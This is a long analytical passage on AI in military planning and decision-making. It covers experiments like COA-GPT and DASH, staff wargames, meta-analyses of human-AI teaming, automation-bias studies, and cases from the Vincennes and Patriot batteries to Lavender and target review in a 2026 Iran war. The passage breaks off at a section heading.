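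MASH also shows how narrow a "course of action" can be in these experiments. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the tool for generating them started with a weapon already matched to a desired effect and added whatever else the mission needed. In the blockade, after someone else had decided to run convoys, such a tool could be told to stop a missile boat and would find an aircraft, a tanker and a jammer.

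The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speed or viability figures for it. Ohlund said the experiment focused on game theory and that the series was moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems would bring the tests closer to strategy, but would also make a result like "97 per cent valid" much harder to define.

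### How a language model writes a plan

The companies in DASH 2 remained anonymous at the Air Force's request, so outsiders cannot easily examine their methods. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an older system, developed for the US Army's research laboratory, that shows how a language model can produce a course of action. The system used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, to plan a river crossing.

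The model receives a written mission to cross the river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective. It also receives the coordinates of four bridges and a list of every unit's type, side and position. In some trials the researchers added an image of the battlefield. The model's standing instructions contain brief extracts from military doctrine and define the two orders it may give. It can order a unit to move to a point and fight anything it meets, or to attack a particular enemy unit.

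A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. COA-GPT's instructions require each plan to include a name, a summary of the strategy and an order for every friendly unit. The summary must explain why the plan is feasible, but the model generates this explanation by predicting text too, so evidence that the plan works has to come from the simulation.

Before that, a commander sees the plan on a map and asks for changes in plain language. In the experiment, the first request was for both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The second was for a scout to go alone to one bridge and for the remaining ground forces to split between the two enemy artillery units. The model rewrote the plan each time.

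Other software then turns the orders into commands in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*. The score rewards units for crossing bridges and destroying enemies, and penalises retreats and losses:

*score* = 10 × (*crossings* + *enemy units destroyed* − *retreats* − *friendly units lost*)

If 14 units cross a bridge, destroy 12 enemy units and lose 5 of their own without retreating, the score is 210. The formula reflects judgments about what matters. Losing a friendly unit cancels out destroying an enemy one, and a unit that crosses a bridge and is then lost leaves the score unchanged. Although the mission is to seize an objective, Goecks and Waytowich list no separate points for seizing it.

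The researchers generated five plans with each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. On average, the text-only version outscored the earlier AI systems even without human feedback. After feedback, the best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert. It also adapted to new forces without retraining, whereas one earlier system had needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn this scenario.

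This result was promising for its time but limited. The simulation was mostly deterministic, so 50 runs of five plans gave much less evidence than 50 different plans would have. The feedback was the same every time and came from people who knew the scenario. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other systems and the expert, perhaps because it gave each unit one order at the start, while the others could keep adjusting their orders. The enemy had few ways to exploit a bad plan, because its ground units followed a script for defending the crossings and its aviation flew a fixed patrol.

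*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) aims to make both the planning and the test more demanding. Separate agents explore routes, assess the situation and coordinate the forces, while another checks limits such as ammunition and weapon range. A simulated opponent then predicts where the most important units are going and directs its defences against them. The system raised mission success by 19.4 per cent and cut operational cost by 41.7 per cent compared with asking a language model for a whole plan in one step. Both sets of plans came from machines, so the results do not show how the system's plans would compare with those of a human staff.

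A reactive opponent is an improvement because a plan that beats a fixed defence may fail as soon as the defence moves. The opponent is still limited by the simulator's rules. In the blockade, it might learn to attack the convoy's tanker first, but it could not offer a ceasefire or pressure a neutral port unless a designer had included those moves.

### AI in planning staffs

Staff colleges have tried AI on broader problems but have measured the results less. In War Room (2024), William Barry and Blair Wilcox describe an AI adviser that joined a US Army War College seminar for 41 hours and advised 23 two-star generals in a wargame about a humanitarian crisis in the Pacific. When one officer asked how long a mechanised battalion would take to drive from a port to its destination, the adviser estimated about six hours and suggested ways to help the move. A Marine Corps participant then proposed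 a change to the plan.

The adviser was also useful when its answer was incomplete. When asked for the three main lessons of a seminar on operational design, it gave a list that helped the instructor notice that two principles were missing and another needed clarifying. Barry and Wilcox think this led to a deeper discussion than the class would otherwise have had. However, Barry had developed the adviser over ten years, and the trial had no comparison group, so a list prepared by a colleague might have helped as much.

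Wilcox was less enthusiastic after later games with a different system. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 wargame in which a team used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at the start, but the players turned to it as soon as they could. Its first plan looked valid but did not account for resource limits, and the players took thirty minutes to realise this. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

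The faulty plan is an example of anchoring, in which a first suggestion limits later thinking. In principle the fault was easy to find, because a staff can compare the ships, aircraft and supplies a plan needs with those available. Software could do the same before displaying the plan. Huang and colleagues built this kind of check into their system, and such a check might have prevented this mistake. It would not stop a team from anchoring on a plan that had enough ships but was based on a poor idea.

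Earlier that month, Army strategists in training had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and neither the students' policy papers nor the AI raised it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the machine could not reason abductively, the same limit that Hunter and Bowen attribute to machine learning. But the students also missed Taiwan, so the exercise does not show a weakness specific to machines, though it does show that adding one will not necessarily widen a group's view. A better test would give the same scenario to many staffs and several current models, then count how many raised Taiwan.

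Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from these games anecdotal. They also report that language models were unreliable at calculation, geographic reasoning and remembering long exchanges in an experiment with officers from US Army Northern Command. Newer models, or models given calculators and maps, may have less trouble with these tasks, so the results are a poor guide to what machines can do in late 2026. The human habit of settling on the first plausible plan may change more slowly than the models do.

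### What games show about strategy

Results from games are much clearer, because the rules determine who won. Google DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top human league in *StarCraft II* in 2019. In 2022 its DeepNash reached the level of human experts in Stratego, a game in which opponents hide the identity of their pieces. That year Meta's Cicero played in an online league for Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate and often betray one another, and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

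| Game | What it shares with strategy | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| ***StarCraft II*** | Hidden movements, scarce resources and long plans against a reacting opponent | A reason to stop short of victory, and unfamiliar kinds of force |
| **Stratego** | Bluffing and guessing intentions from behaviour | Allies, bargaining and outcomes that suit both sides |
| **Diplomacy** | Negotiation, trust and betrayal among several powers | Public opinion, loss of life and disagreement about what counts as winning |

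Cicero comes closest to strategy, and its success is strong evidence that machines can negotiate and anticipate other players. But the game's rules defined success for Cicero as the number of territories it controlled. A government in a blockade has to decide for itself whether the island's food supply, its own ships or its relationship with the rival matters most, and it may change its mind after the first ship is sunk.

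Game-playing systems can also practise the same game many times, while a government may face a particular kind of crisis only once. Huang and colleagues point out that systems trained by trial and error usually need someone to define the situations, actions and rewards beforehand, and may cope badly with new equipment. Language models need less of this preparation, but they are not automatically good at wargames. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) found their strategic reasoning still at an early stage. That finding came from one example model by the Chinese company Zhipu, with fixed rules handling part of the planning, so it is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

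### Why a strategy is hard to score

A tactical plan can be scored against fuel, range and time. If a convoy sails at 12 knots to an island 600 nautical miles from port, the trip takes 50 hours each way. An escort that burns two tonnes of fuel an hour needs 200 tonnes for the round trip, plus a reserve. Software can reject a plan that gives the escort only 150 tonnes, and an officer can confirm the result with a calculator.

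Part of the plan to defend the convoy can be checked with arithmetic. Four escorts with 40 interceptors each have 160 in total, enough to fire two at each of 80 drones. If the rival sends 100 drones, the escorts will run out before they have fired at the last 20. But the number of drones is an estimate of how many the rival has and is willing to risk.

Other parts of the plan depend on how people respond to it.

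| Part of the convoy plan | What can check it | When the answer is known |
|---|---|---|
| **The ships have enough fuel** | Distance, speed and consumption | Before sailing |
| **The escorts can stop an air attack** | Missile stocks, test results and an estimate of the attack | Partly before sailing |
| **Merchant crews keep sailing after a loss** | Past conflicts and talks with shipowners | Mostly after the first loss |
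| **The rival backs down without widening the war** | Intelligence, wargames and past behaviour, all of them disputable | During the war, if ever |
| **The result is worth its cost** | No measurement that everyone would accept | Possibly never |

The last two rows may remain uncertain even after the war ends. If the rival lifts the blockade after six weeks, the convoys may have worked, or the rival's own economy may have forced it to stop. Nobody can rerun those six weeks with a counter-blockade to compare the results. Researchers can test different plans from the same starting position in a simulator, but the comparison is only as good as the simulator's assumptions about the rival.

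Designers can still score a strategy. Suppose that in the first month convoys would deliver 60,000 tonnes with a 15 per cent chance of a wider war, while negotiation would deliver nothing with a 3 per cent chance. If a wider war is as bad as losing *W* tonnes of supplies, convoys score 60,000 − 0.15*W* and negotiation scores −0.03*W*. Convoys rank first if *W* is below 500,000, and negotiation does if it is higher. Ministers have to set *W*, as they do the value of a convoy and the harm of a clash.

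A tool's ranking of the plans also depends on the period it scores. Over six months, convoys carrying 60,000 tonnes a month would deliver 360,000. If talks reopened the port after three months and 150,000 tonnes then arrived each month, the total would be 450,000. A tool that scored six months instead of one would therefore rank negotiation above convoys if it predicted that the talks would succeed.

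Training software on a badly chosen measure of success could also teach it to plan badly. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models in military decisions, warns that rewarding enemy casualties or captured territory could repeat old mistakes about attrition. American commanders in Vietnam counted enemy dead as a sign of progress in a war they did not win. A machine trained on such a measure might get much better at raising the count without helping to achieve the war's purpose.

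Major General Luke Cropsey, who was in charge of the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argued for starting with narrow uses of AI because people still have a fairly good idea of what the result should look like in those cases. This makes sense for choosing weapons, where an experienced officer can notice that a missile will not work through cloud. A reviewer has less to compare a novel campaign plan with, and the plan may look wrong either because it is bad or because it is original.

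Strategy is hard to score whether people or machines produce it. DASH and COA-GPT do not show that software can choose a good concept for a war, and there is no test to show whether generals choose better ones. A blind comparison of human and machine concepts would show which ones experienced officers prefer, but the officers might share mistaken assumptions and favor whatever looks familiar.

Another approach is to test the predictions a concept contains. Before the convoys sailed, staff and software could each estimate the chances that a particular insurer would withdraw, a neutral port would close or the rival would move its submarines. If software gave 100 such events a 70 per cent chance each and about 70 happened, ministers would have some reason to trust its next estimate. They could learn this within weeks, before the war ended.

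## Do people and machines decide better together?

The case for teaming depends on the claim that a person and a machine decide better together than either does alone. The DASH figures mostly compare software's plans with people's, so they give little evidence about this. Researchers have tested the claim in hundreds of other experiments, nearly all outside the armed forces. On average, people made better decisions with software than without it, but the team did worse than the better of the two alone.

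### Two measures of a team

A human-machine team can do better than the human alone but worse than the machine alone. In the earlier example, the escort captain alone got 70 of 100 labels right and the software alone got 80. Suppose the captain overrules 12 of the software's labels, of which 4 were wrong and 8 were right. The team then gets 80 + 4 − 8 = 76 right, which is six more than the captain alone and four fewer than the software alone.

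Researchers call it *human augmentation* when a person and a machine together decide better than the person alone, and *human-AI synergy* when they decide better than either alone. Augmentation is the right test if the law requires a person to decide whether to fire, because the machine cannot decide alone. A navy that is free to automate the sorting of contacts should look for synergy, because without it the navy could get better results by leaving the job to the person or the machine, whichever is better at it.

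### What hundreds of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in Nature Human Behaviour, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared tasks with different scoring systems using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). Human-AI teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone. On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, that would be a gain of 6.4 points and a loss of 2.3.

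The result depended heavily on whether people or the machine were better at the task. The human-machine team beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the machine when the machine was better. Both patterns appeared in one set of experiments that used the same kind of participants and equally accurate software.

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Team | Augmentation? | Synergy? |
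|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% | Yes | No |
| **Classifying bird pictures** | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes | Yes |

People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the machine is wrong. The hotel result fits this explanation, because someone who reversed a random 9 per cent of the software's verdicts would also have scored about 69 per cent. The participants were therefore no better than chance at choosing which verdicts to overrule. If the explanation is right, teams with a human veto will score below the machine on more tasks as machines improve, even while the teams' own scores rise.

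Performance also depended on the kind of task. Teams fell 0.27 short of the better partner when participants chose from a fixed set of options, but came out 0.19 ahead when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. That gain was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work suits teams because it combines parts that need insight with routine parts a machine can do.

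In the blockade, drafting a concept is a creation task, and choosing between convoys, a counter-blockade and negotiation is a decision task. The finding therefore gives some support for letting software help write the concepts, and less for letting it recommend one. But a campaign concept is much harder to judge than a text or an image.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis in October 2026 for generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of the person or the AI working alone. The margins of error overlap with those from 2024, so the shortfall may not have grown, but it remained with newer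 models.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9 per cent, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, and they included only peer-reviewed studies, which tend to lag behind the latest models. Comparing a team with "the better of the two" is also slightly unfair to the team, because the higher score is partly luck. With equally good partners and 50 people in each condition, this might add about 0.08 to the shortfall, too little to explain the full 0.35.

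Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular system. A navy would have to test its own software with its own officers, and test the software alone in the same trial.

### Chess, where the machine kept improving

Chess shows how a human-machine team can change as the machine improves. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

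In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament admitted any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov credited their method of querying the programs and comparing the results. The tournament became the standard example of how a good process can make a human-machine team better than either a strong player or a strong program.

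The programs soon surpassed people. According to ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, contests between the best human and the best program stopped being meaningful in 2005. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports that the gap has since widened. A program beat Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, 14–2 in a series of very fast games, although it started each one without one of its knights.

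If people can still add anything, it should show in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs. ChessBase, which was selling a database of such games, describes people and programs researching openings together. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a player's account in the ICGA Journal, describes how its writer surprised the reigning Russian correspondence champion on move 12 with a new, human-inspired idea prepared well before the game began. In that game, the person contributed by choosing where the machine should search.

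Jon Edwards, who won a world correspondence chess championship, once spent 38 moves forcing his opponent to advance a single pawn, in a sequence that he says no computer would have found. The game ended in a draw. A commenter in the online discussion *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* pointed out that Edwards won only two games in the final, one because his opponent entered the wrong move and the other because an opponent withdrew.

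Almost every game in chess championships where people play with the help of programs now ends in a draw. The human players may add nothing, or modern programs may defend so well that even a real human contribution cannot produce a win. Entering a program without a human partner in the same championships would help to show which is true. Either way, more time does not guarantee that people will improve on the machine. This weakens the argument for a human veto on slow decisions but does not refute it, because strategy lacks the fixed rules of chess.

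### Too much trust and too little

People can make decisions worse by rejecting a machine's correct advice, or fail to improve them by accepting its errors. The second problem, called automation bias, takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the captain fires on an airliner that the software has labelled a drone. In an error of omission, the person does nothing because the machine gave no warning.

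The bias develops most easily with a reliable machine. If software mislabels one contact in 200 and each check takes a minute, an officer will spend more than three hours checking for every error found, and will probably start skipping checks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

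A more accurate machine can be worth having even if it makes its user complacent. If software errs in 5 per cent of cases and its user catches 40 per cent of the errors, 3 errors in every 100 cases get through. If a better version errs in 1 per cent of cases and a complacent user catches only 10 per cent of the errors, 0.9 get through. But if an enemy found a way to deceive the better version, the complacent user would miss most of the resulting errors.

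Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem. People reject a machine's advice even though the evidence supports it, often after seeing the machine make a mistake. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the *USS Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own, which was wrong.

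### How experience changes reliance

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in International Studies Quarterly in 2024) tested both problems on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as the shape of the tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After each answer, most received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

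People's reliance on the AI rose and then fell as their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience, increased. Those with the least background switched their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

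An ideal respondent would switch whenever the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, so a low switching rate is not necessarily good. Respondents who had done badly in the practice rounds provide better evidence. Of their switches that changed whether the answer was right, about half were improvements among those with the least background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. However, only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, so the survey shows little about real experts.

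In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all the analysed trials with AI advice, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. Those trials include ones in which the advice was right. Counting only trials in which it was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the researchers estimated that cadets switched in about 8 per cent and civilians in about 18 per cent.

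This is the best evidence so far that military personnel may resist automation bias better than civilians, but it does not show that military training is the reason. The cadets also knew more about AI, took the test three years later and were much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, and a statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of this difference in skill.

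Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that distrust was far more common than excessive trust. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. They describe these as trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but the analysis includes 516 trials, nearly as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, gives about 524). The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, cadets who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it were counted as rejecting its advice.

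### The study behind the "73 per cent" headlines

Press reports in 2026 were much more alarming about how people respond to machine errors. Digital Today, for example, reported that 73.2 per cent of chatbot users accept AI answers even when the answers are wrong, and that time pressure makes this more likely. The figure comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a University of Pennsylvania preprint that describes three experiments with 1,372 people.

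Participants answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, which has since been superseded. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others.

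In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46 per cent of the questions right. People with access to it got 71 per cent right when it was set to be correct and 32 per cent when it was set to be wrong. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so people with access averaged about 51 per cent, slightly better than people without it and about the same as the chatbot alone. Access also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 out of 100.

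Across the three experiments, participants followed the chatbot's answer in 73.2 per cent of the trials in which they chose to consult it and it was wrong. They rejected its answer and found the right one in 19.7 per cent of these trials, and rejected it but still got the question wrong in the other 7.1 per cent. Many participants never consulted the chatbot. In the first experiment, participants consulted it in 53 per cent of the trials in which it was wrong and followed it in 80 per cent of those, so they adopted its answer in about 42 per cent of all the trials in which it was wrong.

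The evidence on whether time pressure makes people defer more to a chatbot is mixed. In the second experiment, participants with 30 seconds per question followed a wrong chatbot 72 per cent of the time when they consulted it, compared with 75 per cent for those without a limit. The claim that haste makes people defer more comes from Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis, which compared following the chatbot with successfully correcting it. Under time pressure, successful corrections fell by about 12 percentage points to 6 per cent, while failed corrections rose by about 8 points to 14 per cent. Hurried people still rejected some wrong answers but had more trouble finding the right one. A captain with 30 seconds might likewise doubt the software's label but not have time to work out what the contact is.

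### Remedies that researchers have tested

A headquarters could require officers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's, but we cannot tell from either aircraft experiment whether this helps. Every respondent in both experiments answered before receiving advice, so there was no comparison group. Comparing the 18 per cent of civilians who followed wrong advice about aircraft with the 73 per cent in the Pennsylvania study would not settle the question, because the second figure covers only people who had chosen to ask for help. Answering first could also increase aversion to the machine's advice, because people may defend an answer they have already given.

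Other designs make users question a machine's output after they have seen it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that directed attention either to a plan's assumptions or to "what if" questions. Participants rated whether an AI-written plan was ready to use, responded to the prompts, and rated the plan again. This task is closer to staff work than identifying aircraft is, and a planning school could easily copy it. A changed rating may not be a better one, so the school should plant known faults in some plans and count how many the officers find.

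Many designers hope that users will trust a machine appropriately if it reports its confidence or explains its reasoning. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect from either. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such comparisons do not show that explanations caused the gains, because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways.

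Information about an adviser's testing did influence the cadets. They switched answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. The civilians barely responded to the difference. Switching more often for a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate, but in the experiment the adviser was wrong equally often under both descriptions. A navy that overstates its software's reliability could therefore mislead the officers who pay most attention to such information.

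The clearest improvement came from combining payment with immediate feedback. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other participants. They also followed its correct advice slightly more often (92 per cent compared with 88), so they had not simply become suspicious of the chatbot. But they still accepted most of its errors, and because they received payment and feedback together, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

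This is indirect support for training officers on a system's failures. A course could hide errors in realistic exercises and tell officers after each exercise which ones they had missed. Lyell and Coiera's finding about variable accuracy also suggests that people check more when they have reason to expect mistakes. The exercises would also need to include many correct recommendations, since a course made up only of failures could teach officers to distrust a good machine.

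Changing how people and machines share the work may help more than warning people about bias. In most of the experiments, the person and the machine each solved the whole problem, and then the person chose between the answers. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave them separate parts of the task from the start, and the average gain of 0.22 could have been due to chance. By 2026, dividing the work was associated with better results on both measures. On the escort, software might track every contact while the captain considered only what the rival could be trying to achieve. This would work only if the captain had information that the software lacked or understood the rival better than it did.

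### From volunteers to commanders

Few of these participants had any command experience. Many were students or people paid to do small tasks online, and the 2026 analysis found that these online workers gained less from AI than other participants. Commanders might do better because they know their work and take its consequences seriously. They might do worse after months of using a system that has rarely failed, or when they are exhausted and a superior wants an answer. The players in Wilcox and Metcalf's wargame also trusted a faulty AI plan.

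The results apply best to decisions like those in the experiments, in which one person quickly gives an answer that someone can check. Identifying a radar contact is such a decision. By contrast, a staff choosing a concept for a campaign debates it for days, and the debate might expose a machine's error or spread it through the whole group. The staff also doesn't get the immediate feedback that participants received in the Pennsylvania study.

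Strategists also need to recognise when they do not know enough to choose. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that the effect persisted even when the advice was wrong and the experimenters rewarded accuracy. In the blockade, an admiral who admitted not knowing why the rival's submarines had left port might send an aircraft to look for them. Software that always supplied a likely reason could make that search seem unnecessary.

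An armed force could test teaming at this level without waiting for a war. It could give the same blockade scenario to 60 experienced staffs, let half of them use planning software, and have the software also produce plans alone. Some of the intelligence would contain a planted deception, and judges who did not know the source of each plan would record which plans relied on the false information. Comparing the two groups of staffs would show whether the software helped the officers. The force would also need the software-only plans to find out whether the officers improved on what the software could do alone.

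## Is human approval still a decision at wartime speed?

The volunteers in the aircraft and chatbot experiments accepted or rejected one answer at a time, but officers at war have had to approve machine recommendations while under attack, by the hundred, or from files that were years out of date. In these conditions, decision-making that a force calls human-machine can become machine-only in practice.

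### What an approval needs

An approval counts as a decision when the person has enough time to examine the recommendation, some information that did not come through the machine, an understanding of how the machine fails, and real freedom to refuse.

The time a person needs to approve an attack depends on what the approval covers. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists three judgments into which armed forces are bringing AI: the choice of target, the kind of force, and the weight given to likely civilian casualties. A person can approve all three with a single click. An escort captain deciding whether to shoot down a drone over empty sea may need only seconds. A planner approving a strike on a building in a town also has to consider who is inside and what the blast would do to the houses next door.

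Extra time achieves little if the person can only look at the same data again. If the escort's software has labelled an airliner as a drone, the captain could study that label for an hour without finding the mistake, but a lookout's report or an airline timetable could expose it in seconds. Knowing how the software fails helps the captain decide when to check other sources. For example, if it often mislabels aircraft that have just taken off, the captain should check the timetable whenever a contact appears near an airport.

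A "reject" button does not by itself make the captain free to refuse. If the captain must write a report after every refusal but not after an approval, or expects the admiral to overrule any refusal, the captain will approve some recommendations despite doubting them.

An approval can be empty if just one of the four conditions is missing. If each condition held in 80 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 41 per cent.

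### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the *USS Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. Crew members nevertheless told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

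The captain had full authority to hold fire, so a person made this decision. He was in the middle of a gun battle and had a little under four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to shoot. He also depended on what his crew told him, although the ship's system had the correct altitude. Independent information is therefore useful only if it reaches the person who decides.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The designers had written broad criteria for that class to cover many missiles from around the world. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably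 not working. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

The crew chose to fire, but they had little time, almost no independent information and little training in recognising false alarms. Their approval added very little to the machine's classification. In practice this was close to machine-only tactical employment, without the narrow criteria that make a ship's close-in defence acceptable.

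A US Defense Science Board task force later pointed to the large number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. A system that recognised all nine missiles but mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. If it mistook one sortie in 1,000, it would raise 41 false alarms, and more than four in five of its alarms would be wrong. These error rates are invented, but they show that a system can be right about almost every aircraft and still be wrong in most of its alarms, so a crew needs to know how often alarms are false in the conditions it faces.

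### Israel's target lists in Gaza

Air-defence crews have little time to decide because the threat is approaching. Israel's campaign in Gaza raised the question of what human approval means when the attacker sets the pace.

Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that an Israeli system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point had marked up to 37,000. They said the army let officers rely on the lists after checking a sample of several hundred and finding about 90 per cent correct. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Abraham's article, published in +972 Magazine in April 2024, later became part of the record of *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a September 2026 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission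 in the US Congress.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definitions.

If the officers' account is right, the human reviewers decided only whether the target was a man, not whether he was a militant. That check would catch the system's error if it had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a civilian man. If 10 per cent of the 37,000 entries were wrong, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake.

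The army's account is arithmetically possible, because 100 analysts working 12-hour days could have spent 20 minutes on each of the 37,000 entries within 11 days. Both accounts could be partly true if the orders required an independent examination and some officers skipped it. Logs of how long analysts spent on each file and which sources they opened would show how often the examination was skipped.

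### Minutes per target in the Iran campaign

*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the US military used AI more in the 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. In March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated how the Maven Smart System moves a possible target into a single workflow for commanders to consider. Staff previously moved each detection by hand across eight or nine systems. A single workflow leaves less room for copying errors, but it also removes chances for someone to look at a target again.

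The time available for each target follows from three numbers:

*minutes per target* = *reviewers* × *hours each works per day* × 60 ÷ *targets per day*

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) reports that the Trump administration put the total at 11,000 by the 32nd day, an average of about 344 a day. The numbers of reviewers in the table are invented.

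| Reviewers, each working 12 hours | 1,000 targets a day | 344 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 43 seconds | 2 minutes |
| **10** | 7 minutes | 21 minutes |
| **100** | 72 minutes | 3 hours 29 minutes |

A command can spend longer reviewing each target if it adds analysts and lawyers, but not at a step where one commander must approve every target. That commander always has the 43 seconds per target shown in the top row, which is only enough time to approve other people's work. The quality of the decision therefore depends on whether those people met the four conditions.

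Staff choose most first-day targets before a war begins, so they have more time to review each one than the table suggests. Ten reviewers with two weeks to examine 1,000 targets would have about 101 minutes for each. With three days, they would have less than 22. The important figure is therefore the time between the reviewers receiving the list and the first launch.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has claimed that one person planned about 2,000 targets for this war in two weeks. He said half as many had taken 50 to 100 people six months in the 2003 Iraq war. One person working 12 hours a day for 14 days would have about five minutes per target. The 2003 figures imply at least 52 hours of work per target, assuming 50 people and 40-hour weeks. Sankar's company sells the system, so he has an interest in the claim, and preparing a target is only part of reviewing it. Much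 of the work in 2003 was probably clerical, so cutting it did not necessarily weaken the review. But five minutes would rarely have been enough if it had to include a fresh check of what a building was being used for.

### The school in Minab

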